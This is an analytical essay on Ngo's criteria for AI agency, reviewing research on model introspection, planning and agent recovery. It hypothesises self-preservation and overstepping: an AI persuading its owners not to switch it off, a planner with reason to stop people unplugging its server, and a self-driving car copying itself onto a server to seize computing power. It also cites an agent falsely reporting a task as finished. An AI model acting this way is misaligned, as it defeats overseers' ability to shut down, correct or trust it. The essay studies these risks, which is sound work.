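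All these rules assume that a 7 for planning is comparable with a 7 for scale, but Ngo's definitions include no units that would make the scores comparable. Other graded accounts of agency are also imprecise about how to combine criteria. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) lists four characteristics rather than giving a binary definition. The more of them a system has, "particularly in combination", the more agency it has. That phrase suggests a calculation closer to a product than a sum, since in a sum each characteristic adds the same amount regardless of the others.

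### Agency and the content of goals

An AI could score very high on all six criteria without seeking power. Ngo gives the example of an AI that aims to stay subordinate to humans. High scores remove obstacles between having a goal and seeking power, but the AI must also have a goal that power would serve. In the AXRP interview, Ngo said that by an "aligned" system he roughly means an obedient one, which follows the intention of an instruction and then comes back for more, and by a "misaligned" system he means one that seeks power. Obedience in this sense doesn't require poor planning or a short time horizon.

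The reader objects that an AI with the goal of staying subordinate might try to bring about a world in which its subordination is guaranteed. That could take a lot of influence, and the AI might, for instance, stop its owners from retiring it. It has a reason to use all its planning and foresight this way if its goal is a future in which it is subordinate, but not if it treats obedience as a rule about how to act now. However, an AI that follows a rule whatever the results would score lower on consequentialism, so the content of a goal and the degree of agency are not entirely separate.

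Ngo acknowledged in the interview that an obedient AI still has to work out subgoals to carry out an instruction. People want it to do this in general, but to make an exception for humans, so that it never treats manipulating somebody as just another step. Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky that this exception becomes increasingly unnatural as the AI gets better at reasoning about means and ends. He doubted whether this would already be a problem in systems only somewhat better than humans.

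Giving the AI a modest goal may not be enough either. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer of Ngo's draft, imagined a very smart self-driving car whose only goal is to reach Reno as fast as possible while obeying the law and keeping its passengers safe. The car considers whether it is in a simulation. While waiting at a traffic light, it copies itself onto an unsecured server. The copy's task is to take over large amounts of computing power and strike a deal with whoever runs the simulation to put Reno one metre away.

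Kokotajlo called his arguments for this kind of worry shaky. Jaan Tallinn replied that the car still seemed unbounded in an important sense, because a bounded agent would see that the deal was unlikely to work and decline it. Kokotajlo answered that the odds might not be so low, because people already make self-driving cars do things that cut the risk of an accident by tiny fractions of a percent. They disagree about how much an agent will do for a small chance of a better outcome. Ngo's list has no separate criterion for this, since his definitions refer only to the plan the system judges best.

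## Self-awareness: knowing that one is part of the world

To meet Ngo's first criterion, a system must understand that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. An agent needs this because it chooses between actions by predicting what each would lead to. If its model of the world leaves out its own actions, then P(o | a), the probability of outcome o if it takes action a, equals P(o) for every action, and it has no reason to prefer one action over another.

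A Go program is only partly self-aware. Its model includes its own moves and their effects on the board, but not the computer it runs on, so it cannot reason about anyone switching that computer off. To see how much this matters, suppose an AI manages a building project. It can start work at once, which will produce a result worth 100 if it is still running in ten days, but there is a 30% chance that its owners will switch it off before then. Or it can first spend effort worth 5 on persuading them to leave it on, which removes the risk.

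If the AI's model of the world leaves out the AI itself, the model has no variable for whether the AI is running. The AI then values starting work immediately at 100 and persuading its owners first at 95, so it starts work. If the model includes the AI, the value of starting immediately falls to 0.7 × 100 = 70, so the AI persuades its owners first. Similarly, the AI has reason to acquire more computing power only if it knows that its results depend on its computing.

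### Four neighbouring ideas

"Self-awareness" can also mean consciousness, or subjective experience. A newborn baby in pain presumably feels something, but doesn't yet understand that it is one object among others. The AI on the building site needs a variable for whether it is running and some idea of what its actions do, but neither obviously requires it to feel anything. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) also sets aside the question of subjective experience, and notes that theories of consciousness disagree about whether the ability to monitor one's own thoughts is related to consciousness.

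A system can have a first-person point of view without knowing that it is part of the world. A robot vacuum cleaner gets all its information from its own position, for instance that there is a chair leg 20 centimetres ahead, but its map of the room may contain only furniture.

Introspection is access to one's own internal states. A ship's autopilot could model the ship, its fuel and the effects of its steering without being able to examine its own calculations.

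Situational awareness is broader than Ngo's criterion in most respects. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) defines it as knowing one's identity and facts about oneself, making inferences about one's situation, and acting on this knowledge. A laboratory rat that presses a lever to get food has some understanding of the effects of its behaviour, but it doesn't know that it is a rat in an experiment.

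*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) divides self-awareness into knowledge of facts about oneself, self-location, introspection and self-reflection. Self-location, the closest of these to Ngo's criterion, means knowing that certain facts apply to oneself and acting accordingly. Ward uses an example from the philosopher John Perry, in which a shopper sees that somebody is leaving a trail of sugar around the shop and then realises that he is that person. Similarly, an AI might know that systems of a certain kind should send their users regular updates, but send none because it does not know that it is one of those systems.

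Self-reflection means evaluating oneself and one's values, and perhaps changing them. Ward knew of no work that had tested AI systems for this. Ngo's criterion doesn't require it, since an agent can protect itself without evaluating its goals.

### A planner that controls a body

Perry's shopper has to think "that's me" before he will stop and fix his bag of sugar. An AI may not always need this thought. A planner that controls one robot in a warehouse, for example, might have a map of the building from above, showing shelves, forklifts and ten robots. It predicts what would happen if robot 7 took various actions and picks the one with the best outcome. A cable then carries the command to robot 7. Nothing in the planner's model marks robot 7 as the planner's own body.

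The planner will still keep robot 7 charged and out of the way of forklifts, because a broken robot moves no boxes. It might even send the robot to fetch a spare battery. It can protect and equip its body without any concept of itself, because the cable makes the connection that the shopper had to work out. But if someone moved the cable to robot 8, the planner would keep choosing moves for robot 7 while robot 8 carried them out, and its model could not represent what had gone wrong.

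The planner also has no reason, at first, to protect the server it runs on, because in its model robot 7 does whatever the planner picks, whether the server is on or off. But suppose the planner learns from maintenance records that robot 7 stands still whenever a certain server loses power. Once this ordinary fact about two objects is in the model, keeping the server on is a means to moving boxes, and the planner has a reason to stop people from unplugging it.

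That planner seems self-aware enough for Ngo's purposes. To reason its way to power, a system has to know how its computation affects the world. It can do without the word "me" as long as something else connects the plan to the right body. The case also helps show what it means for self-awareness to come in degrees. A system's model of the world may include only its outputs, or also its body, or also the hardware that does its thinking.

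### Ngo's conjecture about language models

Ngo observed that human intelligence seems tied to a first-person perspective, but he thought AI might be different. An AGI trained on abstract, third-person data might develop a highly sophisticated model of the world that didn't include itself or its outputs. He suggested that a sufficiently advanced language model or physics model might be like this.

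The way developers train language models made this plausible. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of an existing text. Its outputs don't change what comes next, so representing their effects wouldn't obviously improve its predictions. Ward cites a 2023 paper by Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, who similarly argued that language models lacked a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the results. They thought this loop might soon close, and expected models to become more self-aware when it did.

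A model might also learn what it is as a by-product of learning other things. *Taken out of context* (2023), by Berglund and colleagues, describes several ways this could happen. The model might work out that its training text comes from a small, skewed fraction of the times and places in which people have used language, and that being a certain kind of language model would explain this. It might predict text written by similar models more easily by using a form of introspection. Its training data might also contain transcripts of people testing similar models for self-knowledge.

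This last possibility is the main reason to doubt later experiments, because a model's output that it is a language model may only repeat what its training data says about language models. The doubt doesn't apply to Ngo's other example, a physics model trained only on the motion of particles, because its training data contains nothing about AI. His guess about that model looks as reasonable now as it did in 2020.

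### What language models know about themselves

In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has over 13,000 questions in seven task categories, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs*. Some questions are about facts, such as which model is answering or when its training data ends. Others are harder to answer from general reading about AI, such as how many tokens (the chunks into which a model divides text) the model uses to represent part of its input. Ward reports that the best models of the time scored above chance but significantly below the human baseline, and that training models to interact with people improved their scores.

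As Lindsey describes the results, several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, were fairly good at predicting their own outputs. But when two decision rules applied equally well to a situation, every model was only marginally better than chance at predicting which rule it would use.

Correct answers to the factual questions are weak evidence of self-awareness. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, only because it was trained to say so. A better test is whether it can report something about itself that it couldn't have read. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same data could, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions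 changed too. They took this as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves.

Song and colleagues disagreed. They argued that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and that a model resembles itself most. After accounting for this similarity, they found no extra advantage for a model predicting itself.

*Tell me about yourself* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, avoids the problem of learned text. The researchers trained models to make high-risk decisions, using data that never explicitly mentioned this tendency. When asked to describe their attitude to choosing between lotteries, the models gave answers such as "risk-seeking", which they couldn't have read about themselves because the tendency was new. Some models could also tell whether they had a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger), even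 when the trigger was absent.

It is still unclear how much self-knowledge this involves. Lindsey describes a follow-up in which researchers produced both the risky behaviour and the awareness of it by adding a single vector to a model's activations, and takes this as a sign of introspection. A simpler reading is that whatever pushes a model towards risky options also pushes it towards the word "risk-seeking", in which case the model may not be representing anything about itself.

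### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey's own experiments test whether a model's reports depend on its internal state. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* announced the results in October 2025. The most capable models tested were Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For each of 50 random words, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about the word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. The resulting vector roughly represents the word's meaning. Lindsey added this vector to the model's activations while asking it whether it detected an injected thought.

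To succeed, a model had to report a thought before mentioning the word, and then identify the word correctly. The order mattered because a model that mentioned the word first could infer the answer from its own reply. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. Without an injection, no released model claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, and warns that models may invent details about what the thought feels like.

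Models that had only been through pretraining failed the test. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same in open-weight models and looked for the stage of training when the ability appears. The pretrained version of Google's Gemma3-27B claimed to detect a thought about as often in trials with an injection as in trials without one (42.3%). In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, the ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Training on the better responses alone didn't produce it.

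The topics of those pairs made surprisingly little difference. Pairs from any single domain produced the ability to some extent, and removing any one domain did not eliminate it. That counts against the idea that models learn to pass this test by imitating text about AI. The researchers also traced part of the mechanism in Gemma, where some internal features respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise produce a default answer of "no".

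Training can hide the ability as well as create it. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation, even though its intermediate layers carried clear signs of the injection. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%.

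So text about AI can greatly change what a model says about itself. But false positives rose by just 0.6%, which suggests that the Qwen model wasn't only imitating the document, since imitation should have made it claim to detect injections that never happened. It was still not very good at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61 without the document, while perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would carry about 3.17.

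### From self-knowledge to effects on the world

Ngo's criterion is that a model knows it is part of the world. A model could detect every injected concept and still represent the world as if its answers never reached anybody. The failure of pretrained models fits his conjecture but is weak evidence for it, because a model might represent itself as part of the world without being able to monitor its activations.

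Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer. Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced its reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". The model usually called the word an accident when asked whether it had meant to say it. Lindsey then repeated the exchange, but added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations before the forced reply. Opus 4.1 became more likely to say it had meant the word, and would make up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the vector after the reply had no similar effect. The model was therefore using its earlier internal state to judge whether it had meant to say the word.

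Recognising one's own outputs is part of understanding that one's behaviour affects the world. But the effect here is only a word in a conversation, and the model doesn't need to know what a reader might do because of it.

A more direct test would make the right answer depend on the model's influence. Suppose a navigation app will show a model's traffic forecast to every driver in a city with two bridges. If the model forecasts that a share x of the traffic will use the north bridge, the share that does is f(x) = 0.9 − 0.8x, because drivers avoid a bridge they expect to be busy. In the past, 20% of the traffic used the north bridge. A model that forecasts 20% will be badly wrong, because 74% will then go there. The only forecast that stays true after drivers have read it is 50%, the solution to x = f(x). A model could still answer 20% even if it knew that it was an AI, who made it and where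 its forecast would appear.

Language models that act as agents have more opportunity to learn about such effects than the text predictor Ngo had in mind. An agent that edits a program, runs it and fixes its own error must connect its outputs in some way to what it reads next. In their grid experiment, Arghal and colleagues could also decode roughly where the model placed itself on the map. But that position, like robot 7 in the warehouse, is a marker that the model has to move. A model could track it accurately without representing the computer that chooses the moves, and so without any reason to care whether someone switches that computer off.

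## Planning and flexibility: making plans and revising them

Ngo's planning criterion is the ability to consider a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones. Flexibility is the ability to adapt those plans as circumstances change, while keeping the same goal. An agent that keeps changing its goals is less coherent in Ngo's terms.

"Planning" covers how many plans a system considers, how long they are, and which kinds it never considers. For example, an office assistant program that can do ten things, such as searching files, sending an email or buying computing time, has 10⁶, or a million, possible six-step plans. If it considered a random half of them, many would still include buying computing time. If it instead never considered buying computing time, 9⁶ = 531,441 plans would remain, also about half, but none would include the purchase. If it considered only single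 steps, it would have just ten plans, one of which would be to buy computing time.

Which plans a system leaves out can matter more for safety than how many it considers. Kokotajlo's self-driving car, which copied itself onto a server to reach Reno sooner, would not have done so if it had only considered ways of driving.

### Restricting the plans a system considers

Ngo expected highly intelligent agents to be able to make extensive and sophisticated plans by default, but thought that, like humans, they might not always use the ability. Their training might have led them to consider only restricted types of plan. Myopic training is an attempt to produce agents like this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, training favours actions that lead to a high value of

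r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. In its simplest form, myopic training sets γ to 0, so that an action gets credit only for its immediate result. Suppose an agent can finish a task now for a reward of 10, or spend this step getting access to a faster computer and earn 50 at the next. With γ = 0.9 the faster computer is worth 45, and training favours getting it. With γ = 0 it is worth nothing.

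This removes one incentive to learn long plans, but doesn't stop a system from considering them if it has learned to do so in some other way. Short plans also don't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. A chess program that looks only one move ahead can still choose moves that help it win much later, if it has learned to judge positions by how often they lead to a win.

Ngo's other example is a question-answering system that considers only plans of the form "first figure out subproblem 1, then figure out subproblem 2", and so on. It could consider a huge number of plans, and they could be very long, but none would involve doing anything other than thinking. How much protection this gives depends on what counts as a subproblem, since one might be how to word an answer so that the user buys the system more memory.

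Adam Shimi thought systems like these could still be goal-directed, and that limiting a system's actions or the context it sees mostly makes a deceptive plan harder to carry out. Ngo agreed that a restriction doesn't guarantee a lack of goal-directedness, but called it one contributing factor. He pointed out that people also often limit their plans to what they have seen others do, and thought this "definitely makes us less goal-directed".

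I think each of them is right about a different kind of restriction.

A chess player forced to play without a queen has fewer options but tries just as hard to win, which supports Shimi. A player who has a queen but never considers sacrificing it will miss some wins, and can fairly be said to pursue winning less thoroughly. Ngo's criterion concerns what a system considers, so only the second player should score lower on planning.

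### Planning without replanning, and the reverse

Suppose an automatic ferry has to cross a river 400 metres wide to a jetty directly opposite. It moves through the water at 2.5 metres per second, and the current flows at 1.5. Before leaving, the ferry compares thousands of courses and picks the fastest, which is to point upstream at the angle that cancels the current. Its speed across the river is then √(2.5² − 1.5²) = 2 metres per second, so the crossing should take 200 seconds. When the ferry is halfway across, someone closes a sluice upstream and the current stops. The ferry keeps its heading, moves upstream at 1.5 metres per second for the remaining 100 seconds, and hits the bank 150 metres from the jetty.

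A second ferry makes no plan and keeps its bow pointed at a lamp on the jetty. In a steady current it follows a curve and takes 400 × 2.5 / (2.5² − 1.5²) = 250 seconds, which is 50 seconds longer than the first ferry takes. But it still arrives if the current stops. If there were an island in the middle of the river, the second ferry would run aground and keep pushing towards the lamp, while the first would have plotted a course round the island.

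The second ferry fits Ngo's definition poorly. If flexibility means adapting one's plans, this ferry has nothing to adapt because it makes no plans, yet it copes with the change better than the ferry that planned.

The first ferry could avoid its mistake by recalculating every ten seconds, though this would take more computing. If the river's current never changed, recalculating would not help. This fits Ngo's suggestion that inflexible agents might arise in environments where one initial plan is usually enough, or where making plans competes with carrying them out.

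### The digger wasp

Ngo wrote that an inflexible agent might display "sphexish" behaviour. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word from *Sphex*, a genus of digger wasp. In the story behind it, a wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to check the burrow. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times without pulling the cricket straight in.

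The story is much less reliable than its fame suggests. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879. Fabre did see the forty repetitions, but in another colony of the same species, the wasps stopped checking after a few trials and dragged the cricket straight in. At a further site, they checked every time. The Peckhams, who also studied insects, later found that an American *Sphex* stopped checking after they moved her prey several times.

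The version most cognitive scientists know, published by the engineer Dean Wooldridge in 1963, leaves all this out, although his likely source describes the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Keijzer concludes that digger wasps very often don't repeat themselves endlessly, and that in some cases they have practical reasons for checking again.

"Sphexish" is still a useful word for a real kind of failure, even if the wasp is a poor example of it. The stubborn wasps showed some flexibility, since they noticed each time that the cricket had moved and fetched it back. But they failed to drop a step that had become pointless.

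In Ngo's other example of inflexibility, many AIs help to develop plans, so any one of them can carry out a plan but can't rethink it very well. Suppose several AIs work out how to move a hospital's records to a new database, and another AI receives only the resulting list of commands. Step 6 copies the records and step 7 deletes the old ones. If the copying fails halfway, this AI may go on to step 7, because nobody told it that the deletion depended on a complete copy. The group could still be flexible if this AI can recognise trouble and send the problem back to the planners.

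### Planning in a network with no built-in planner

Reinforcement learning can be model-based, where the system has an explicit component for predicting the results of its actions, or model-free, where it has none. Ngo predicted that an AGI trained in a model-free way would plan with an implicit model anyway. He also thought that the architecture of a model-based AGI would reveal very little about how it thinks.

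In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in a small system. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. Planning matters because one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent's network is model-free and does three rounds of computation before each move. The researchers counted it as planning only if it formed plans that influenced its actions and evaluated those plans by predicting their consequences.

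To look for plans, they trained linear probes on the network's activations for each square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever would. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to build these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

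In some games the agent first planned an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. In others it changed which target it planned to move a box to. The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. As it waited, the decoded plans became better predictions of its later moves.

A network can contain information without using it, so Bush and colleagues then altered the plans to test whether the agent used them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and it normally took the short one. They added the vector for "never step here" to squares on the short path and, on the first square of the long path, a vector pointing along that path. The agent then took the long path and solved the level in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on which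 layer they altered. Random vectors of similar size had the same effect in 27.8% to 33.7% of cases. When they tried to make the agent push a box the long way round, they succeeded in 56.2% to 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% to 31.5% with random vectors.

This is good evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists largely of selected examples. The result gives Ngo's prediction some support, but Sokoban is an easy test. The game rewards planning heavily, and the network has a position for each square of the board, which makes a plan easier to represent and to find. The researchers report similar evidence from a different kind of network and from a version of *Pac-Man*, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

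### Planning a rhyme

Developers don't build planners into language models either, and they pretrain the models only to predict the next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". The model could have improvised until the last word and only then looked for a rhyme.

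The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model out of 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit" instead. Steering the model towards a different ending worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

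Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or their features missed some of the plans. When it did plan, it represented at least two possible endings, but it planned only one line ahead and represented a target word rather than a full sequence of steps, so it showed a little planning by Ngo's standard.

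Other researchers have since looked for the same thing in models whose weights are public. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues proposed much simpler tests and applied them to rhymes and question answering. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compared probes at the line break with probes at the first position after it, using 1,200 couplets written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Google's Gemma-3 models, the line-break probes were more accurate by 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. These figures show where information about the rhyme is located, but not whether the models use it.

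*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) separates two effects that occur together in Claude. In forward planning, a model's representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words leading up to it. Steering the rhyme features in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters changed the rhyme, but the paper found no strong backward planning. These models seem to represent a rhyme in advance without adjusting the earlier words much to fit it.

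### Recovering when a long task goes wrong

Language models that work as agents have to make and revise much longer plans than this. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) treats adapting a plan as a distinct ability and tests whether a model can revise a plausible plan for a household task after learning that some of its assumptions were false.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, came close to testing flexibility as Ngo defines it. They started from tasks that an agent had solved by typing commands into a computer. For each task, they found a condition the successful strategy relied on, such as permission to save files in a certain folder, and changed it without telling the agent. They left the goal unchanged and kept only altered tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once.

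On one set of 140 pairs of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on the altered ones. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. Success on the original tasks did not perfectly predict flexibility. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks by 94.5% to 89.4%, but lost to it on the altered ones by 74.2% to 61.9%.

Performance may have dropped partly because the altered tasks are harder. To separate this from the difficulty of working out what had changed, Singh and colleagues also told the agents about the change, but not how to deal with it. This recovered a substantial fraction of the lost performance. Agents that weren't told often came across evidence of the change but failed to work out what it meant. The weaker ones tended to repeat approaches that had already failed, which is sphexish in the sense of the story.

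Agents do better when the environment gives them repeated signs that something is wrong. In the survival game of *ASIWorld* (2026), every agent that began to starve eventually found food and ate it, though agents often needed a lot of trial and error to recover from mistakes. The same agents struggled with multi-stage tasks when no error prompted them to act.

Errors in office work can stay hidden for a long time. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to place a user's usual order with a restaurant. It failed to open the order history at step 3, carried on, and wrongly reported at step 43 that it had finished. The researchers examined 619 failed runs by six agents on long tasks that mostly involved several applications. When the error came to light during the run, a median of 17 steps had passed since the mistake that caused it.

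They then replayed each agent's failed runs to points between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake and had the agent continue without a warning. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of recognising that something was wrong, 44.0%, when it continued from five steps after the mistake. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of completing the task in at least one of three attempts, 25.5%. The agents had already failed these tasks, so the rates are probably lower than they would be for errors in general.

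Noticing the error helped little. Averaged across the six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent noticed the error and 12.2% when it didn't. Agents often identified a problem and then left it alone, or repaired only some of its consequences. Once a wrong figure has spread from a spreadsheet to an invoice and an email, the agent needs a new plan that corrects all three.

Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen model on 8,577 examples of recovery from an earlier mistake. The rate at which it noticed errors rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. An equal amount of training on successful runs from the same workflows raised it only to 23.6%. This fits Ngo's claim that inflexible agents arise where the first plan is usually good enough, because an agent that learns only from successful runs rarely sees a plan that needs replacing. The recovery examples also helped when the model started a task afresh.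 On the 184 tasks from which the researchers built their longer workflows, its success rate rose from 9.2% to 24.5%, compared with 13.8% after training on the successful runs. On 200 web tasks from outside the training environment, it rose from 24.1% to 34.9%.

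## Consequentialism and scale: which outcomes count, and how far

By consequentialism, Ngo means that an agent chooses between plans by ranking their outcomes. Scale is how much distant outcomes affect that ranking.

Ngo uses "consequentialism" to mean choosing actions by their expected outcomes, regardless of what the chooser values. A burglar who picks the house with the best jewellery and the worst locks is consequentialist in this sense. In moral philosophy, the word refers to the theory that the right thing to do is whatever has the best results, and most versions count everybody's interests. A philosopher can defend that theory without always choosing by outcomes herself, for example if she answers emails in whatever order they arrive.

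Ngo considered humans far from fully consequentialist. We often obey deontological constraints, as when someone keeps a promise that it would be slightly better to break. We also restrict the types of reasoning we endorse. Someone might refuse even to work out how much money it would take for them to betray a friend. A reader commented that the exceptions are much broader, because people also act out of habit or instinct, copy each other, and do things that feel rewarding in themselves.

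Someone who keeps a promise may have compared the outcomes and decided that they don't settle the matter, but someone acting out of habit hasn't compared anything. One way to detect a habit is to change the outcome and see whether the choice changes. Suppose a woman cycles home over the same bridge every day, and reads at lunch that the bridge has closed. If she takes another route that evening, she had been choosing the bridge because it got her home, but if she still rides to the bridge, she was following a habit.

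Activities that feel rewarding in themselves are harder to classify. Someone who dances for fun chooses it for its outcome if the outcome includes enjoying the evening. Ngo's criterion rules out less as the definition of "outcome" broadens, and this is a bigger problem when the goal is to follow a rule.

### When the goal is a rule

Ngo argues that an agent can frame its goals in terms of any concepts it has, including concepts of outcomes in the world, deontological rules or its own thought processes. He points out that people who want to be moral or cooperative often think about which types of action to take or which decision procedure to use, not just about results. This fits awkwardly with his list of criteria, because an agent whose goal is to follow a rule could pursue it perfectly and still score badly on consequentialism.

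Suppose three AIs negotiate contracts, and each disfavors lying in a different way. The filtering AI rejects every plan in which it tells a lie, then ranks the remaining plans by profit. The crusading AI ranks plans by the total number of lies that anyone will tell, and prefers fewer. The rulebook AI sends the first reply that its rules permit, without comparing outcomes. Suppose also that one lie to a rival firm would make the firm cancel a fraudulent sales campaign, preventing thousands of lies. The crusading AI tells the lie, and the other two don't.

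Whether a rule-following planner is less of an agent or an agent with a different goal depends on which of these designs it has. The crusading AI is fully consequentialist but has an unusual goal. The filtering AI is a little less consequentialist than a pure profit-seeker, since it won't consider lying to get a good result. But it may compare thousands of deals by their results, and it would easily count as an agent by Ngo's standard of scoring highly on most of the criteria. The rulebook AI scores close to zero on consequentialism, and probably on planning too.

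To tell the designs apart, we have to know how each AI reaches its choice, as Ngo's preference for a cognitive definition would lead us to expect. Writing a utility function for the filtering AI isn't enough to show that it is a consequentialist. We can write one that gives minus infinity to any history in which the AI lies, but we can also write one for the rulebook AI, using the same method that lets us describe a twitching robot as optimal.

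Adam Shimi suggested expressing goals in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The formula F(deal) is true if there is a deal at some point, and G(¬lie) is true if there is never a lie. Shimi thought goals of the "never" form looked deontological. However, the formula doesn't specify how an agent should pursue the goal. An agent could follow G(¬lie) by choosing not to lie at each moment. Or it could try to maximize the probability that it never lies, perhaps by switching itself off so that it can't.

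In a transcribed conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether following a rule departs from consequentialism, which Yudkowsky describes as navigating a path through time to a destination. Ngo asked about an agent whose concept of honour leads it to turn down money. He observed that people often don't see such concepts, such as an instinct not to kill, as a means to an end, although evolution produced them by optimisation. Yudkowsky replied that this shows a flaw in humans' understanding of their own consequentialist structure, not a departure from it.

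Ngo and Yudkowsky were partly using "consequentialism" to mean two different things. Ngo's criterion is about how the agent itself chooses. If an instinct spread because it helped our ancestors survive, survival explains why we have it, but a person acting on it needn't be aiming at survival. Survival is like a design objective here, which can differ from the agent's own goal. Yudkowsky is right, though, that people can choose by consequences without putting them into words, as a goalkeeper does when diving towards where the ball will be.

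Ngo and Yudkowsky still disagreed about how well consequentialism carries over to unfamiliar environments. Ngo argued that evolution shaped human consequentialism for a different environment, so it works in a new one only if the new one is very similar or if people can reflect on what they are doing. Yudkowsky thought it carried over because the pattern behind it is simple, and simple patterns can generalise across weak similarities. He didn't count the instinct not to kill as one of these patterns, and doubted that it was universal across cultures. Suppose an AI has learned never to deceive people because honesty worked well in training. It may stay honest in a new environment if it learned honesty as a rule, but if it learned honesty as a means to good results, it may give it up once deception works better.

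### How sensitive a choice must be

Shimi also asked what it means for an agent's choice to be sensitive to distant effects. It might mean that the agent prefers long-term plans, that it doesn't discount the future, or that it counts near and far things equally. Ngo meant only that what an agent expects to happen far in the future, or on a large scale, will sometimes change what it chooses now. Shimi pointed out that this must be a matter of degree, since a system that favours the long term in a single case is very different from one that focuses on it.

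Taken literally, "sometimes" excludes very little. Suppose an agent prefers option A, which is worth 10 today, to option B, which is worth 9 today but also has an effect a year from now. If the agent discounts the future by 1% a day, that effect counts for 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%, of its full value, so the agent will switch to B if the effect is worth more than about 39. If the agent discounts by 10% a day, the effect has to be worth about 50 quadrillion. Both agents are sensitive to distant effects in Ngo's sense, because a large enough effect a year away would change what they do today, but in practice only the more patient one is. The size of the effect needed to change the agent's choice would be a reasonable way to grade scale, though Ngo doesn't propose a way to grade it.

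Scale covers distance in space as well as time, and the two can vary separately. An aid worker may care about people on another continent but never think beyond next month's food deliveries. A farmer who plants oaks for his great-grandchildren may not care what happens in the next valley.

### The Riemann hypothesis, the cup and the coffee

A reader asked Ngo why he thought that only agents with large-scale goals would be dangerous, citing two well-known thought experiments in which the AI's goal sounds modest. In one, an AI whose final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis turns the Solar System into a computer to do it. In the other, an AI that manages a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. In his reply, Ngo conceded that "large-scale" might be a bad word.

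Ngo replied that the argument behind these examples is invalid because it skips the most important step, explaining what it means to "give an AI a goal". In modern machine learning, developers train a system rather than typing a goal into it. For example, they might reward it each time it solves a maths problem, in a setting where all it can do is think. The system could then have the goal of solving maths problems by any means possible, or of solving them by thinking. The rewards fit both goals equally well, but Ngo would call only the first large-scale.

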